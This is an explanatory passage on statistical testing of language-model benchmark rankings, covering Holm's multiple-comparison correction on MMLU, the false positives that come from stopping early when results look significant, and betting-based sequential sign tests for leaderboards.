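Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, using Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

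| Higher scorer | Lower scorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points |

Without correction, these three gaps would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Holm's method gives them all a corrected p-value of 0.065 because it multiplies the smallest of the three by three, then raises any later corrected p-value that would fall below an earlier one to match it.

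The count of three nonsignificant gaps is probably too high. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat each model's answers as if they came from a separate set of questions. If pairing halved the variance, as it did for JEV and Luna Decisions, the three p-values would be around 0.001 to 0.002, and all eight gaps would be significant after the correction. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired analysis would find fewer nonsignificant gaps if the models tend to get the same questions wrong. The reanalysis shows how much a correction can change how certain a ranking looks, but it doesn't show that these three pairs of models are equally good.

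### Stopping when the result looks good

Each question costs money, so researchers often look at the results so far before paying for more. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators routinely stop runs early because of budgets, withdrawn models or interim results. Stopping because the money ran out is harmless if the scores didn't influence the decision. But if researchers check the p-value repeatedly and stop once it falls below 0.05, each check adds to the chance of a false positive.

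In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe calculated how quickly the false positive rate grows when a researcher tests normally distributed data at the 5 percent level at equally spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The exact sign test has the same problem. Running it after each of 20 discordant pairs and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 4.1 to 10.7 percent. With no limit on the number of questions, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

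A researcher who decides in advance how many times to test the data can use a stricter threshold for each test. For five equally spaced tests, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method sets the p-value threshold at about 0.016 for each one. But many evaluations have no fixed schedule, and leaderboards add results indefinitely.

### Betting on each disagreement

The betting method described earlier for bounded scores also gives a sign test that a researcher can check after every question. The gambler, again starting with one dollar, now bets on which model will win the next discordant pair by choosing a number θ between 0 and 1. A win for A multiplies the money by 2θ, and a win for B multiplies it by 2(1 − θ). If each model has an even chance, the average multiplier is

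½ × 2θ + ½ × 2(1 − θ) = 1

so the game is fair. As before, the test rejects as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

This rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent at any stopping time. Imagine many gamblers who each start with one dollar, bet on comparisons between two equally good models, and stop if they reach 20 dollars. They still average one dollar each, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If a share q of them reached 20 dollars, those gamblers alone would contribute 20q to the average, so q can't exceed 1/20. Jean Ville proved this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses it to rank language models.

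The best θ depends on how much better one model is, which nobody knows beforehand. The gambler can get round this by spreading the first dollar evenly over all values of θ and leaving each share to grow or shrink. After b wins for A among m discordant pairs, the total is

2^m / ((m + 1) × C(m, b))

For 15 wins against five, this is 1,048,576 / (21 × 15,504) = 3.2 dollars, far short of 20. The ordinary exact test gives p = 0.041 for the same result, but a test that allows stopping at any time requires stronger evidence.

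| Discordant pairs | Closest split that rejects, one exact test | Closest split that rejects, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | none |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 17 to 3 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 36 to 14 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 66 to 34 |

Kotawala tested a nearly identical version, which splits the dollar among 98 values of θ. In simulations based on two real comparisons, its false-positive rates were 3.5 and 4.3 percent. It needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items on average as an ordinary test planned for the true gap between the models. But researchers seldom know the gap in advance, and the betting test can stop early when the gap is large. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that sequential methods may need almost the whole benchmark when models are closely matched.

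Kotawala also recounted the unresolved gaps, which the benchmarks are too small to detect reliably, under stricter requirements.

| Allowance made | Open LLM Leaderboard (40 pairs) | MMLU-Pro (9 neighbouring pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 |
| Multiple comparisons | 14 | 4 |
| Continuous monitoring | 14 | 5 |

Correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.1. Continuous monitoring multiplies it by about the same on MMLU-Pro, which Kotawala describes as a coincidence. The two allowances are separate, so a leaderboard that ranks many models and updates continuously needs both, plus one for related questions.

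The extra unresolved pair under monitoring is ranks 5 and 6, where Reflection-70B beat Arcee-Blitz by 1,680 disagreements to 1,454. Kotawala writes that these data fail to cross the sequential threshold, but the formula above gives about 77 dollars, well over the 20 needed, so the result is significant even with continuous monitoring. The power does fall short, since reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 12,400 questions and MMLU-Pro has 12,032. Ranks 8 and 9 better illustrate how monitoring makes significance harder to reach. Their split of 787 to 684 has an ordinary p-value of 0.008, but leaves the gambler with only 1.20 dollars.

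The bets are fair only if the next disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, regardless of earlier results. Questions drawn independently from a population on which the models are equally accurate meet this condition, but a fixed list may not. If A is better at law, B is better at chemistry by the same margin and the law questions come first, the gambler can reach 20 dollars before the chemistry questions begin. Shuffling the questions removes this problem. When questions come in clusters, each bet should be on a whole cluster.

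Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, developed a betting method for leaderboards that rerun a fixed benchmark. The method updates its bets after each complete run and stakes on each block of questions in proportion to the block's size, so that model A's advantage on some blocks can cancel model B's on others. In their simulations of ten models, it kept the chance of making any false claim, across all pairs of models and all checks of the results, below 5 percent. With ordinary t-tests repeated after every run, that chance rose well above 5 percent even with Holm's correction, which accounted for the number of pairs but not for the repeated checks.

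The method uses a version of Holm's correction for bets. Suppose there are six comparisons, and five of the six gamblers still have one dollar each. The sixth then needs 115 dollars instead of 20, because 115 brings the average of all six to 20.

Gao and colleagues compared ten open models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking over all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. Their method established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, but still could not separate those three models after 20. These conclusions are about the models' average scores on GSM8K's own questions, and more runs can't show whether they hold for new questions.
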